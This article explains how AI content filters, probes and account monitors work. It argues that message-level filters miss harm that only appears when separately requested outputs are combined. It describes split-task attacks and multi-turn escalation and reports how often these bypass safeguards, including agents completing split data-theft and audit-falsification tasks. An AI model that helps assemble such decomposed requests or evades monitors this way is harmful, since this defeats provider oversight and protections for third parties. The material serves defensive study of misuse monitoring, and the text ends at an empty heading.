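# Harms that pass content filters because each individual output looks benign

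## How AI content filters work and what they look at

A content filter for a language model is software that checks users' requests and the model's replies, and stops exchanges that break the provider's rules. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run filters on their chatbots and on the interfaces (APIs) that let other companies' software use the same models. The strictest filters cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, where one good answer could help someone do serious damage.

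Most filters judge one message or one conversation at a time. This works when the text is harmful on its own, as with a request for instructions to build a bomb. It works much less well for aggregate harm, which exists only in a collection of outputs. For example, one person could commit fraud by posting five thousand product reviews, each of which looks like something an ordinary customer might write.

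### The layers of screening

A request to a large provider's model usually goes through several checks, which differ in what they examine and how early they can intervene.

| Layer | What it reads | When it acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | The conversation so far | While the model composes its reply |
| Input classifier | The user's prompt | Before the reply begins |
| Output or exchange classifier | The reply as it grows, alone or together with the prompt | During the reply, which it can cut off |
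| Probe | The model's internal activity as it processes the text | Before or during the reply |
| Account review | Records of many conversations from one customer | Afterwards |

The first filter is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Because this filter is the model's own behaviour, it fails when someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks with the other safeguards switched off. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of them, while Astra refused 91.5% and let about one in twelve through. The comparison somewhat favours Astra because OpenAI built the prompts to beat earlier models.

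Classifiers, separate models that only label text, back up the main model. Anthropic's first such system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the reply as the model produced it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may help with (such as college chemistry homework) and what it may not (such as making chemical weapons agents). According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the two classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

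This division of labour meant that the output classifier did not receive the prompt, so it could miss replies that look harmless until they are read beside the prompt that gave their words a special meaning. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced an "exchange" classifier, which checks the prompt first and then repeatedly checks the growing reply in the context of the conversation. In the paper's tests, people tried to break both designs, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The old design had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. The exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, roughly half the rate, but used 50% more computing.

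To use less computation, Cunningham and colleagues arranged the checks as a cascade, in which a lightweight check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally intensive one. The first check can be overly sensitive because a flag at that stage leads to a second check, not a refusal. During a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage of the final version escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

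Counts of one and two are too small to rank the newer designs against each other. The drop in refusals is also probably smaller than in the usual comparison, which uses the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the old design on production traffic. The reduction in computing is much clearer, since the final system needs about a fortieth of what the exchange classifier needs.

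Most of that saving comes from the first stage, which is a probe. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model processes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and throws away. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed h, so the probe adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

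Google also uses probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that read only the input and check it for requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was long prompts. The simplest probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request inside a large amount of ordinary code barely changes the average. This probe missed 99% of such attacks. A probe that scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score missed 3% of them.

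Long conversations were harder than long prompts. The same improved probe missed 8.6% of short attack requests but 26% of conversations that began innocently and turned malicious over several turns. Part of that gap is a weakness of probes in particular: Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as the judge, also missed 8.6% of the short attacks but only 13.5% of the escalating conversations. Kramár and colleagues got their best results from a combination. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and hands the uncertain middle, about 8% of cases, to the language model. (The error bars are wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.)

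The first tier of OpenAI's cascade checks only whether a conversation touches biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, classifies the reply against a written list of threats and blocks high-risk replies. In higher-risk uses, classifiers that read Astra's activations can also pause the reply partway while another check runs. The reasoner comes second for practical reasons. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that a related reasoning model is slow and expensive to run, and that ordinary classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it.

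A system can send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests. At first, even "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though the same question soon went through normally.

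The last layer acts on accounts, mostly after the fact. OpenAI tells developers that an organisation which repeatedly sends high-risk requests will get errors and a warning email, and will lose access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also lists warnings and account termination among the company's measures. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a way to find accounts that warrant such measures. A language model condenses each interaction into a few hundred tokens, then reads hundreds of these summaries together, typically all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. A human reviewer checks the reports that look concerning.

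Account review can also change what the faster layers do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that accounts the company rates as higher risk get a model that refuses more and are checked by monitors that read more context. Careful users presumably avoid this closer scrutiny because their accounts are never rated higher risk.

### How to measure a filter

Four numbers come up again and again in studies of monitors. Suppose a monitor checks 10,100 sessions, of which 100 are harmful (the counts are invented):

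| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 80 out of 280, or about 29%, so most of the people this monitor flags have done nothing wrong.

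Precision depends heavily on how rare misuse is. If the same monitor faced 10 harmful sessions instead of 100, only 8 of its 208 flags would be correct, a precision below 4%. Real misuse is probably rarer still, which is why providers worry so much about false positives. When Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds for their probes, for example, they weighted an error on ordinary harmless traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

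The fourth number, AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two harmful sessions score 9 and 6, and three harmless ones score 7, 3 and 2, the monitor orders five of the six possible pairs correctly (it fails on 6 against 7), for an AUC of 0.83. A monitor with a good AUC can still have poor recall at the very low false-positive rates that a provider can tolerate.

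Figures that look comparable often measure different things. The 0.05% rate in Constitutional Classifiers++ is a share of all queries, including harmful ones, so it only approximates a false-positive rate, and it doesn't measure recall. The figure published for Fable 5 is per session. In Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions ran without any fallback to the weaker model. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of messages independently, it will flag at least one message in about 5% of 100-message sessions.

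### Message, session, account, group of accounts

The smallest unit a monitor can evaluate is a message, which is one request or one reply. A message-level filter is a classifier that decides whether to block a message based only on its text. The next largest unit is a session, which is one continuous conversation or agent run. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) A session's trajectory is the ordered record of everything in it, including tool calls and their results. An account includes all of one customer's sessions. The largest unit is a group of accounts, which may belong to one person or to several people working together. A cross-account monitor compares activity from different accounts.

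These boundaries are less clear in practice. An exchange classifier takes more than one message as input, so it falls between the first unit and the second. Some API requests carry no conversation identifier, and OpenAI acknowledges that its monitor for misbehaving agents cannot link these requests into a trajectory. One API account may also belong to a company with thousands of users. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that such companies attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for the individual end user, which lets OpenAI block one person without cutting off everyone else.

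*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by three choices: which part of the record it reads, when it scores, and how it computes the score. Two monitors can therefore behave differently even if both read the full session. One might score it after every message, and the other only at the end, when it is too late to stop anything.

### Monitors with and without memory

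Write x_t for the request that reaches the monitor at step t. A stateless monitor computes its verdict from that request alone:

C(x_t)

A stateful monitor also keeps a record S of earlier activity. It judges the new request in the light of the record so far, and then updates the record:

C(x_t, S_{t−1}), followed by S_t = U(S_{t−1}, x_t)

U is whatever update rule the designer picks. S can be as small as a running total or as large as a store of full transcripts.

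Chat software normally sends the earlier conversation along with each new request, so *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) defines x_t as the new request plus the model's context so far. A stateless monitor may therefore have access to a very long conversation, but not to a different one, even if the same user finished it a minute ago.

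For example, a classifier might give each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the filter might block anything at 0.8 or above. If one user makes five requests in separate conversations and each scores 0.3, a stateless monitor lets all five through. A stateful monitor could add up each account's scores and flag the account for review once the total reaches 1. It would flag this user at the fourth request, when the total is 1.2. It would also flag a computer security teacher who asked four questions that each scored 0.3, so stateful monitoring creates a new kind of false positive.

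Researchers have designed filters that consider evidence from many requests together. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that keeps a buffer of each user's past queries and responses, and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. A 2026 system by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues pools evidence across users. It groups similar requests from different accounts, and once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them side by side.

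### Three routes to aggregate harm

Harm can build up across outputs in three ways, and some of it provably escapes any filter that checks each message separately. First, harmless parts can combine. A cover letter, a work history and a set of interview answers are each routine requests, but together they can get a fictitious person hired for a remote job. Second, volume and timing can make a normal action harmful. The same kind of click used to test a web page can defraud advertisers when it is repeated on their advertisements all day. Third, a conversation can change gradually, as when someone asks for help eating a little less and, dozens of small steps later, has a plan for starving.

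Split-task misuse, in which someone gets AI help with a harmful task by asking for harmless-looking parts separately, takes the first route. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. On the second route, the wording may hold no clue, and a monitor has to rely on behaviour signals (evidence from how someone uses the system, such as rate, repetition or links between accounts) instead of content signals (evidence from what a text says). On the third route, the evidence is in the text but spread thinly across the conversation. OpenAI tests Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the whole conversation can make it clear.

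## Why judging one message at a time must miss some harms

With better training, a message-level filter misjudges fewer messages. But even a filter that judged every message correctly would miss some harms, because the evidence it needs is in messages it doesn't have access to.

### The argument step by step

The fictitious remote worker needs a cover letter, a work history and a set of interview answers. Call these outputs a, b and c, and let H(S) be the harm that someone can do with a set S of outputs. Then

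H({a}) = H({b}) = H({c}) = 0, but H({a, b, c}) > 0

The harm of the set is not the sum of the harms of its parts. If it were, any collection of harmless outputs would be harmless too, and a good message-level filter would be enough. Since it isn't, the filter runs into trouble:

1. Many people ask for a, b or c for ordinary reasons, and their requests can read exactly like the misuser's.
2. A message-level filter uses only the text, so it has to treat identical texts identically.
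3. If it allows all three parts, the misuser collects all three.
4. If it blocks one part, say the cover letter, it blocks it for every honest job-seeker as well.

Refusing at random doesn't solve this problem. If the filter refuses half of all requests for cover letters, it refuses honest users as often as misusers, and a misuser who asks five times still has a 97% chance of getting at least one letter.

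In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) also conclude from their experiments with split tasks that a filter cannot recover context the user never reveals, and that tightening it indiscriminately would block a lot of legitimate technical help.

How much this matters depends on how often people request the parts for ordinary reasons. The provider only has to block one part to stop a plan, so it can choose the one with the fewest ordinary uses. If almost nobody else asks for that part, a message-level filter can stop the plan while refusing few legitimate requests. It must refuse more of them when there are many harmful combinations, because the provider has to block at least one part of each. Blocking too much leads to a filter like the one Claude Fable 5 briefly had, which reacted to "What is protein?" A plan to post five thousand fake reviews has no rare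 part to block, since each part is just another review.

This limit comes from missing information, not from a lack of computing power. Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, no efficient prompt filter exists. That is a different kind of limit, which a filter with unlimited computing power might overcome. But such a filter still couldn't tell the honest cover letter request from the dishonest one, because the two can be the same word for word.

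### Permitted outputs that add up to a forbidden one

The argument entered the research literature on language models with Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*. They describe a filter as a function that returns a text unchanged if it belongs to a permitted set P, and otherwise replaces it with something permitted, such as a refusal. They then write a forbidden text w as

w = S({e₁, e₂, …, eₙ})

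where each e is a permitted part and S is the structure, meaning the knowledge of how the parts fit together. A user who asks for each part in a fresh conversation gets every one of them past the filter, which never encounters w. One of their examples is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, because its separate functions can each look benign. They also credit Isaac Asimov with spotting the loophole in fiction: several robots each carry out a step that seems innocent, and together they poison someone.

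The same paper also applies Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, to show that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether the program's behaviour is acceptable. It adds that a model able to encode its replies could produce text that looks harmless to the filter but means something else to a user who knows the code. In the extreme case, a filter that permits only two replies can still leak anything, because each choice between them carries one bit of information and enough bits can encode any text.

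These two claims matter less in practice than the one about combining parts. Rice's theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The bit-by-bit scheme needs strange instructions that a filter on prompts could well detect, whereas splitting a task needs no such instructions.

Extracting harmful information this way requires a user who knows how to split up the request and reassemble the answers. Glukhov and colleagues give the limiting case of a model that outputs single letters. It technically supplies all the parts of any forbidden text, but only someone who already has the text could put them in order. A message-level filter therefore still protects against people who don't know what to ask for, though their number will vary with the kind of harm. This protection may be weakening, because a second AI model can supply the structure.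 In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had a weak model without strong safeguards do some of the splitting and reassembly, and concluded that even a perfectly aligned model can enable harm without producing a malicious output.

The other big assumption is that the filter has no memory. A year later, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, extended the argument to tasks whose parts are spread over several accounts or several publicly available models, and concluded that nobody could then track the whole. That seems too strong for accounts at a single company, which may be able to link them. It is much closer to the truth when the parts come from different companies, or from a model running on the user's own computer. The paper also leaves out filters that use a model's internal activity, on the grounds that these offer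 no clear guarantees. The omission hardly matters for split tasks, because such a filter gets no information about a conversation the model never received.

### Putting a number on the leak

If no single reply is forbidden, a provider needs some other way to say how much harm a series of replies has done. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes to measure what the misuser has learned. Take a question whose correct answer the provider wants to keep from misusers. Let p₀ be the misuser's confidence in that answer before talking to the model, and p₁ the confidence afterwards. The leak is

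p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm measures the proportional growth in the misuser's confidence, and the factor p₁ gives that growth more weight when the misuser ends up nearly sure. With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 is a leak of about 2. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but the leak is only 0.02, which is reasonable because the misuser's confidence is still very low.

The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, keeping only those that a filter flagged when they were asked directly. A small "attacker" model broke each question into harmless-looking ones, sent them to a larger model behind filters, and then answered the original question. The 2024 preprint of the paper compares this with PAIR, a jailbreak method that keeps rewriting a prompt. With one of the attacker models, average leakage on biology questions was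 0.95 for splitting and 0.43 for PAIR. Leakage of 0.95 corresponds to confidence rising from 25% (a blind guess among four options) to about 81%. Splitting also triggered the filters less often, about 0.3 times per attack compared with 1.2 for PAIR, in attacks that typically took six exchanges. On chemistry questions, splitting's advantage with the same attacker model was small enough to be chance.

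In the published version, splitting again did better across several target models, including one trained to forget dangerous material. But answering multiple-choice questions correctly is very different from carrying out an attack, and domain experts had not judged the knowledge in these questions to be explicitly dangerous. The experiment shows that information gets past the filters, but gives little evidence of how much damage it could do.

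The more general part of the paper is about defence. Suppose a provider guarantees that no single reply leaks more than ε on average, whatever the misuser asks and already knows. Over k replies in separate conversations, the total leak is then at most

kε + D

where D accounts for dependence between the replies. D is zero if the replies are independent of one another once the forbidden answer is fixed, and in that case the leaks simply add up. D can also be the whole problem. If someone splits the code of a safe into two random-looking numbers that sum to it, each number leaks nothing and the pair leaks everything, so a limit on each reply gives no protection at all. Aggregate harm in its purest form is all D.

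Even when D is zero, the limit can make the service much less useful to honest users. The preprint describes a simple defence that gives the real reply with probability t and an empty one otherwise, where t is ε divided by the largest possible leak from any single reply. Suppose, with invented figures, that the provider will tolerate a total leak of 1 over 40 questions and that the worst single reply leaks 2. Then ε is 1/40, or 0.025, and t is 0.025/2, or one real reply in 80. An honest user's expected benefit shrinks by the same factor on questions where the provider applies the defence.

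A cleverer defence can do better, but only up to a limit. Glukhov and colleagues prove that what an honest user can learn is at most the sum of ε, whatever part of the user's question would remain open even to someone with the forbidden knowledge, and any information that steers the misuser towards harmless answers. Under this bound, someone asking for help with a poem loses little, but a vaccine researcher could lose a great deal because a weapon-maker wants much of the same information.

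A provider seems unlikely to run such a defence as written. It would need a list of forbidden answers, a fair idea of what misusers already know, and the worst-case leak over every possible question. It would also need to enforce k, which is difficult if people can open new accounts. The theorems are more useful as an account of the trade-offs any defence has to make.

A related paper, *Bits Leaked per Query*, covers jailbreaks and the extraction of hidden instructions from the attacker's side. An attacker who accepts an error of at most δ needs at least log(1/δ)/I questions, where I is the information each reply leaks about the target. Halving the leak doubles this minimum. If the same holds for split tasks, a provider that can't stop the leak can still reduce it, which forces the attacker to ask more questions and gives a monitor that remembers earlier questions more evidence.

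### What a longer history can show

Suppose one user in 10,000 is a misuser, and misusers are 1.3 times as likely as other users to send a certain type of message. One such message raises the probability that its sender is a misuser only from 0.01% to 0.013%, so no sensible filter would block it.

Bayes' rule says how the evidence accumulates. If the messages are independent, each one multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

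odds after n messages = (1 / 9,999) × 1.3ⁿ

After 20 messages the odds have grown 190-fold, and the probability of misuse is about 2%. After 40 they have grown about 36,000-fold, and the probability is about 78%. A message-level filter stays at 0.013% every time. (Even at 78%, more than one in five of the users with such a record is innocent.)

This argument depends heavily on messages being independent, but people send them in runs. A chemistry student who asks one question about solvents is likely to ask several more, and the later ones reveal little about the student beyond what the first did. The table compares the textbook case, where messages are independent, with one where they come in groups of four that effectively repeat each other, so only one message in each group counts as new evidence.

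| Messages | Independent, ratio 1.3 | Groups of four, ratio 1.3 per group | Independent, ratio exactly 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 40 | 78% | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 80 | over 99.9% | 1.9% | 0.01% |

A monitor that treated the messages as independent would report 78% after 40 messages, when the correct figure is 0.14%, and would flag a great many students.

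The example also makes detection look easier than it is, because all 40 messages point towards misuse. Real users mix suspicious messages with ordinary ones, which slightly lower the odds of misuse. Suppose 13% of a misuser's messages are suspicious, compared with 10% of everyone else's. Each suspicious message still multiplies the odds by 1.3, but each ordinary one multiplies them by 0.87/0.90, or about 0.97. A typical misuser would then have to send about 2,000 messages before the monitor reached even odds.

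The last column of the table shows the hard limit on detection. If a misuser is exactly as likely as anyone else to send each message, every message multiplies the odds that the sender is a misuser by 1, so those odds are the same after a million messages as before the first.

That column also assumes independence, but dropping the assumption can help the monitor here. Suppose 10% of ordinary users ask for part A and 10% independently ask for part B, so 1% ask for both. Among misusers, 10% ask for both parts and the rest ask for neither. Either request alone has a ratio of 1, because 10% of each group makes it, but seeing both from the same user has a ratio of 10. A monitor would miss this evidence if it added up separate suspicion scores instead of scoring the combination. Reading a user's history is pointless only when the whole history is equally likely from both kinds of user. The monitor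 then needs other evidence, such as a link to an account that the provider has already banned.

These figures also assume that all the messages come from one account. If a misuser spreads the 40 independent messages evenly over eight accounts, each account has only five, and its probability of misuse is about 0.04%.

### The same problem in statistical databases

Database researchers met this problem in the 1970s. A statistical database, such as a census or a hospital's records, is supposed to answer questions about groups without revealing anything about a particular person. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that the obvious safeguard, refusing any question about a very small group, achieves little.

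Their example is a made-up college with 12 employees, whose database refuses questions about fewer than two people or more than ten. Someone wants to know the salary of Dodd, the only female professor of computer science. The database won't answer that directly, but it will answer these:

- The total salary of all five women is $90,000.
- The total salary of the four women who are not computer science professors is $75,000.

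Dodd therefore earns $15,000. Both questions cover groups of an acceptable size, and an honest analyst might ask either one.

The second group is a "tracker", a permitted group that lets someone work out the answer to a forbidden question. This one works only for Dodd, but Denning and colleagues also found general trackers, which work for everyone in the database. Let q(C) be the total for a forbidden group C, let T be the tracker, and let Q be the total for the whole database. Then

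q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − Q

because the first two terms together count everybody once and the members of C one extra time. In the example "men" is a general tracker, and the sum for Dodd is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000. If the database refuses groups smaller than k, any group with at least 2k people inside it and 2k outside it will serve. Almost all databases have such a group, and it is usually easy to find. Raising k far enough to rule trackers out would make the database nearly useless for statistics, and even then would not reliably protect the records.

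*Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) points out that the access controls of its day did not take into account the information already given out. Message-level filters have the same fault. The natural remedy for databases was query auditing. Before the system answers a new question, it checks whether the answer, combined with all the earlier ones, would reveal something secret.

Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), compare "memoryless" controls with "audit based" ones, which are close to stateless and stateful monitors. The simplest audit refuses any question about a group that overlaps too much with a group already asked about. This defeats trackers but makes the database nearly useless, because once the system has released a total for everybody, it has to refuse nearly every later question.

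A more refined system, the "audit expert" of Chin and Ozsoyoglu, works out exactly what a user could deduce. It stores the answered questions as rows of a matrix with one column per person. For three people, the total for everybody is the row (1, 1, 1), and the total for the first two is (1, 1, 0). Subtracting the second row from the first gives (0, 0, 1), the third person's salary, so the system refuses the second question. The computation for each new question grows with the square of the number of people, and Denning and Schlorer thought the system might be practical for small databases. It does not stop a user from learning a salary approximately, or from learning the combined pay of two people when the user already knows one of the two salaries.

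Refusals can also leak information, a problem that *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) tries to solve. Suppose a system reveals that the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Carl is $90,000, then refuses to give the highest among Ann and Ben. If it refuses only when an answer would expose someone, the refusal reveals that Carl earns $90,000. Some later auditors avoid this by basing the decision to refuse on past questions and answers, not on the true answer to the new question. A chatbot with memory could have a similar problem, since a refusal that depends on earlier requests may show a misuser which combination of requests the provider is watching for.

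The other line of defence was to add noise to the answers, and it led to differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006. It guarantees that including or leaving out any one person's record changes the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most e^ε. After k such answers, the factor is at most e^(kε). The factors multiply as they did in the Bayesian example, where each message multiplied the odds by 1.3, but here the designer caps each factor in advance. The operator can set a limit on the total ε, called the privacy budget, and stop answering when it is reached. With a budget of 1 and an ε of 0.1 per answer, the database gives ten answers.

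Glukhov and colleagues hope that AI safety will follow the same path, from removing obviously sensitive items to limiting the total information leaked. The comparison is good, but the remedies don't carry over easily. An average salary is still useful when it is off by 1%, but a computer program with 1% of its characters changed probably won't run. The audit expert also works from an exact specification of which numbers are secret, so it can calculate which sums reveal them. Nobody monitoring a chatbot can do the equivalent for fraud or malware. Even with a pre-approved list of just 1,000 replies, a provider would have to check more than 166 million combinations of three.

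## Experiments on harmful tasks split into harmless-looking parts

An experiment on split-task misuse has to show both that a model will answer harmless-looking questions and that the answers let someone do harm they couldn't have done otherwise. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person or a weaker model does at a harmful task with the AI system than without it. If a weak model writes working malware in 10% of attempts alone and in 30% with a stronger model's help (invented figures), the uplift is 20 percentage points.

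The "without" figure is the hard one to get right, because splitting a task makes each step easier, adds a stronger model, and may add software to organise the work, all at once.

### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

In 2024 Jones and colleagues tested pairs of models, each with a strong model that refused harmful requests and a weak one that mostly complied. The strong model did the difficult but harmless part of a task, and the weak model did the easy but malicious part. In the main test, each pair had to write code that did a given job but contained a deliberate security flaw. The test had 300 tasks, built from 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each.

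Llama 2 70B, one of the weak models, succeeded on 2% of the tasks alone, and Claude 3 Opus, the stronger model, succeeded on none. Together they succeeded on 43%. When Llama did both parts itself, it succeeded on only 3.3%, so nearly all of the improvement must come from Claude's work rather than from splitting the task.

The 43% success rate came from the pairing with the biggest gain. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus. Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%, and Llama 2 13B reached just 4% with Opus. In a separate test on hacking scripts, the best pair succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 11% for its weaker model alone.

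GPT-4 graded the code by reading it, because having security experts check 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. The researchers graded one test by hand, on explicit images, without knowing which models had produced each image. In that test, the pair succeeded 14% to 54% of the time, depending on the type of scene, compared with at most 12% for either model alone, so the automatic grader doesn't fully explain the advantage of pairing.

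### Larger models give more useful parts

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how the result depends on which model answers the harmless-looking questions. One model, with its refusals removed, turned each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions and later assembled the answers. Only the answering model varied. Four language models then compared the assembled results in pairs and chose the one in each pair that gave more practical help towards the goal.

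Within two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the larger models' answers tended to win. Refusals also made the results less harmful, but only when they were complete. DeepSeek's chat model refused 11% of the questions outright, the highest rate of any model, and its results were comparatively harmless. GPT-5.2 refused only 2% outright and partially refused 19%, the highest partial refusal rate, and its results were still among the more useful to a misuser. A reply that declines the worrying part of a question and answers the rest can still contain the piece the misuser wanted.

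The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect better models to be riskier here. Let R be the chance that k assembled answers from a model add up to something forbidden, and let R* be the same chance for answers drawn from the distribution of text that the model learned from. If the model's answers to each question diverge from that distribution by Δ on average (measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), then

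|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

Better models have a smaller Δ, which forces R towards R*. If the pieces of a dangerous plan are scattered through the training data, a better model comes closer to reproducing all of them. But the theorem doesn't determine whether R rises or falls as Δ shrinks. It is also loose. With five questions, it rules out nothing until Δ drops below 0.4, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Refusal training deliberately moves a model away from the text it first learned from, so the result probably fits raw models better than commercial ones.

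### Agents that carry out each part

Unlike a chatbot, which can only supply text, an agent can carry out the steps of a harmful task itself. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark that tests what happens when someone gives an agent a harmful task in pieces. It has 253 tasks set in a simulated company with working databases, file storage, code repositories and chat. The tasks include stealing data, falsifying audit records and tampering with invoices. A language model splits each task into about six subtasks, and the agent receives each one in a fresh conversation, so the steps are connected only by the state of the company's files and databases.

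To check that the subtasks looked harmless, the researchers gave each one to three guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe requests. The models had no information about the parent task or the neighbouring steps. They labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of the subtasks harmless. On a random sample of 150 subtasks, human judgements agreed with the guard models 95% to 99% of the time.

Even if only 3% of subtasks look harmful, about 17% of six-part tasks would contain at least one, assuming the harmful-looking subtasks are spread at random. A provider that reviewed an account after a single flag might therefore catch some of this misuse, even with a filter that checks each message separately.

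Seven agents then attempted every task, both whole and split. Six of them behaved similarly: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.3. The seventh, the small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused much less to begin with.

| | Whole task | Split task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six agents: refused | 88% to 96% | 5.5% to 17% |
| Six agents: completed | at most 2.8% | 43% to 68% |
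| Qwen3-Coder-30B: refused | 24% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B: completed | 16% | 32% |

A split task counts as refused if the agent declined any part of it. Mistakes in operating the software caused 68% to 97% of agents' failures to complete split tasks. More capable agents sometimes completed fewer split tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer than GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers attributed this to overthinking.

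An agent's refusal of a whole task is a poor guide to how it handles the parts. A similar gap appears within single conversations. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco and found that the models ranked differently under single-prompt and multi-turn attacks. The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18% with a single prompt to 73% over several turns, while attacks on Amazon's Nova Lite became less successful.

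Fewer refusals explain only part of the increase in completed tasks. Qwen attempted about 76% of the whole tasks and completed about a fifth of those. If it had refused nothing and done equally well on the rest, it would have completed about 21% of all tasks, but it completed 32% when the tasks were split. The remaining increase presumably came from the steps being shorter and easier. For the other six agents, which refused nearly every whole task, the drop in refusals must matter far more.

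DecompBench gives weaker evidence about uplift. Its control was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, which completed none of the whole tasks. That shows the tasks are too hard for a small model from 2024, but not that they are too hard for the best open model a misuser could run today. Qwen completed 16% of the whole tasks even with its safety training intact.

About a quarter of DecompBench's success checks also depend at least partly on a language model's judgement. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) avoids this by attacking the finished software. It contains 199 sequences of three routine-looking programming jobs that together introduce a security hole. Nine coding agents did the jobs one at a time, without remembering earlier conversations, and an automated attack then tested the result. Between 53% and 86% of the sequences ended in exploitable software, and the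 agents refused only twice in total. When four of these agents received the same change as a single request, the rate was between 0% and 20%. The Claude agents mostly refused, while the OpenAI agents mostly wrote a secure version.

The researchers re-ran 100 of the successful attacks by hand and confirmed all of them. However, the rates apply only to carefully designed sequences. Steinberg and Gal discarded about half of roughly 400 candidate sequences, many because the attack didn't work reliably.

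The paper also tests whether agents do better when they remember the earlier jobs. The share of exploitable results fell from 86% to 63% for GPT-5.3, from 53% to 43% for Claude Opus 4.6, and only from 62% to 60% for GPT-5.4. The paper says that memory closes about half of the gap between split and whole requests, but these figures amount to 35%, 20% and 4% of the gap, respectively. Remembering all the parts is therefore not enough, because the agent also has to work out what they add up to.

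### Isolating the stronger model's contribution

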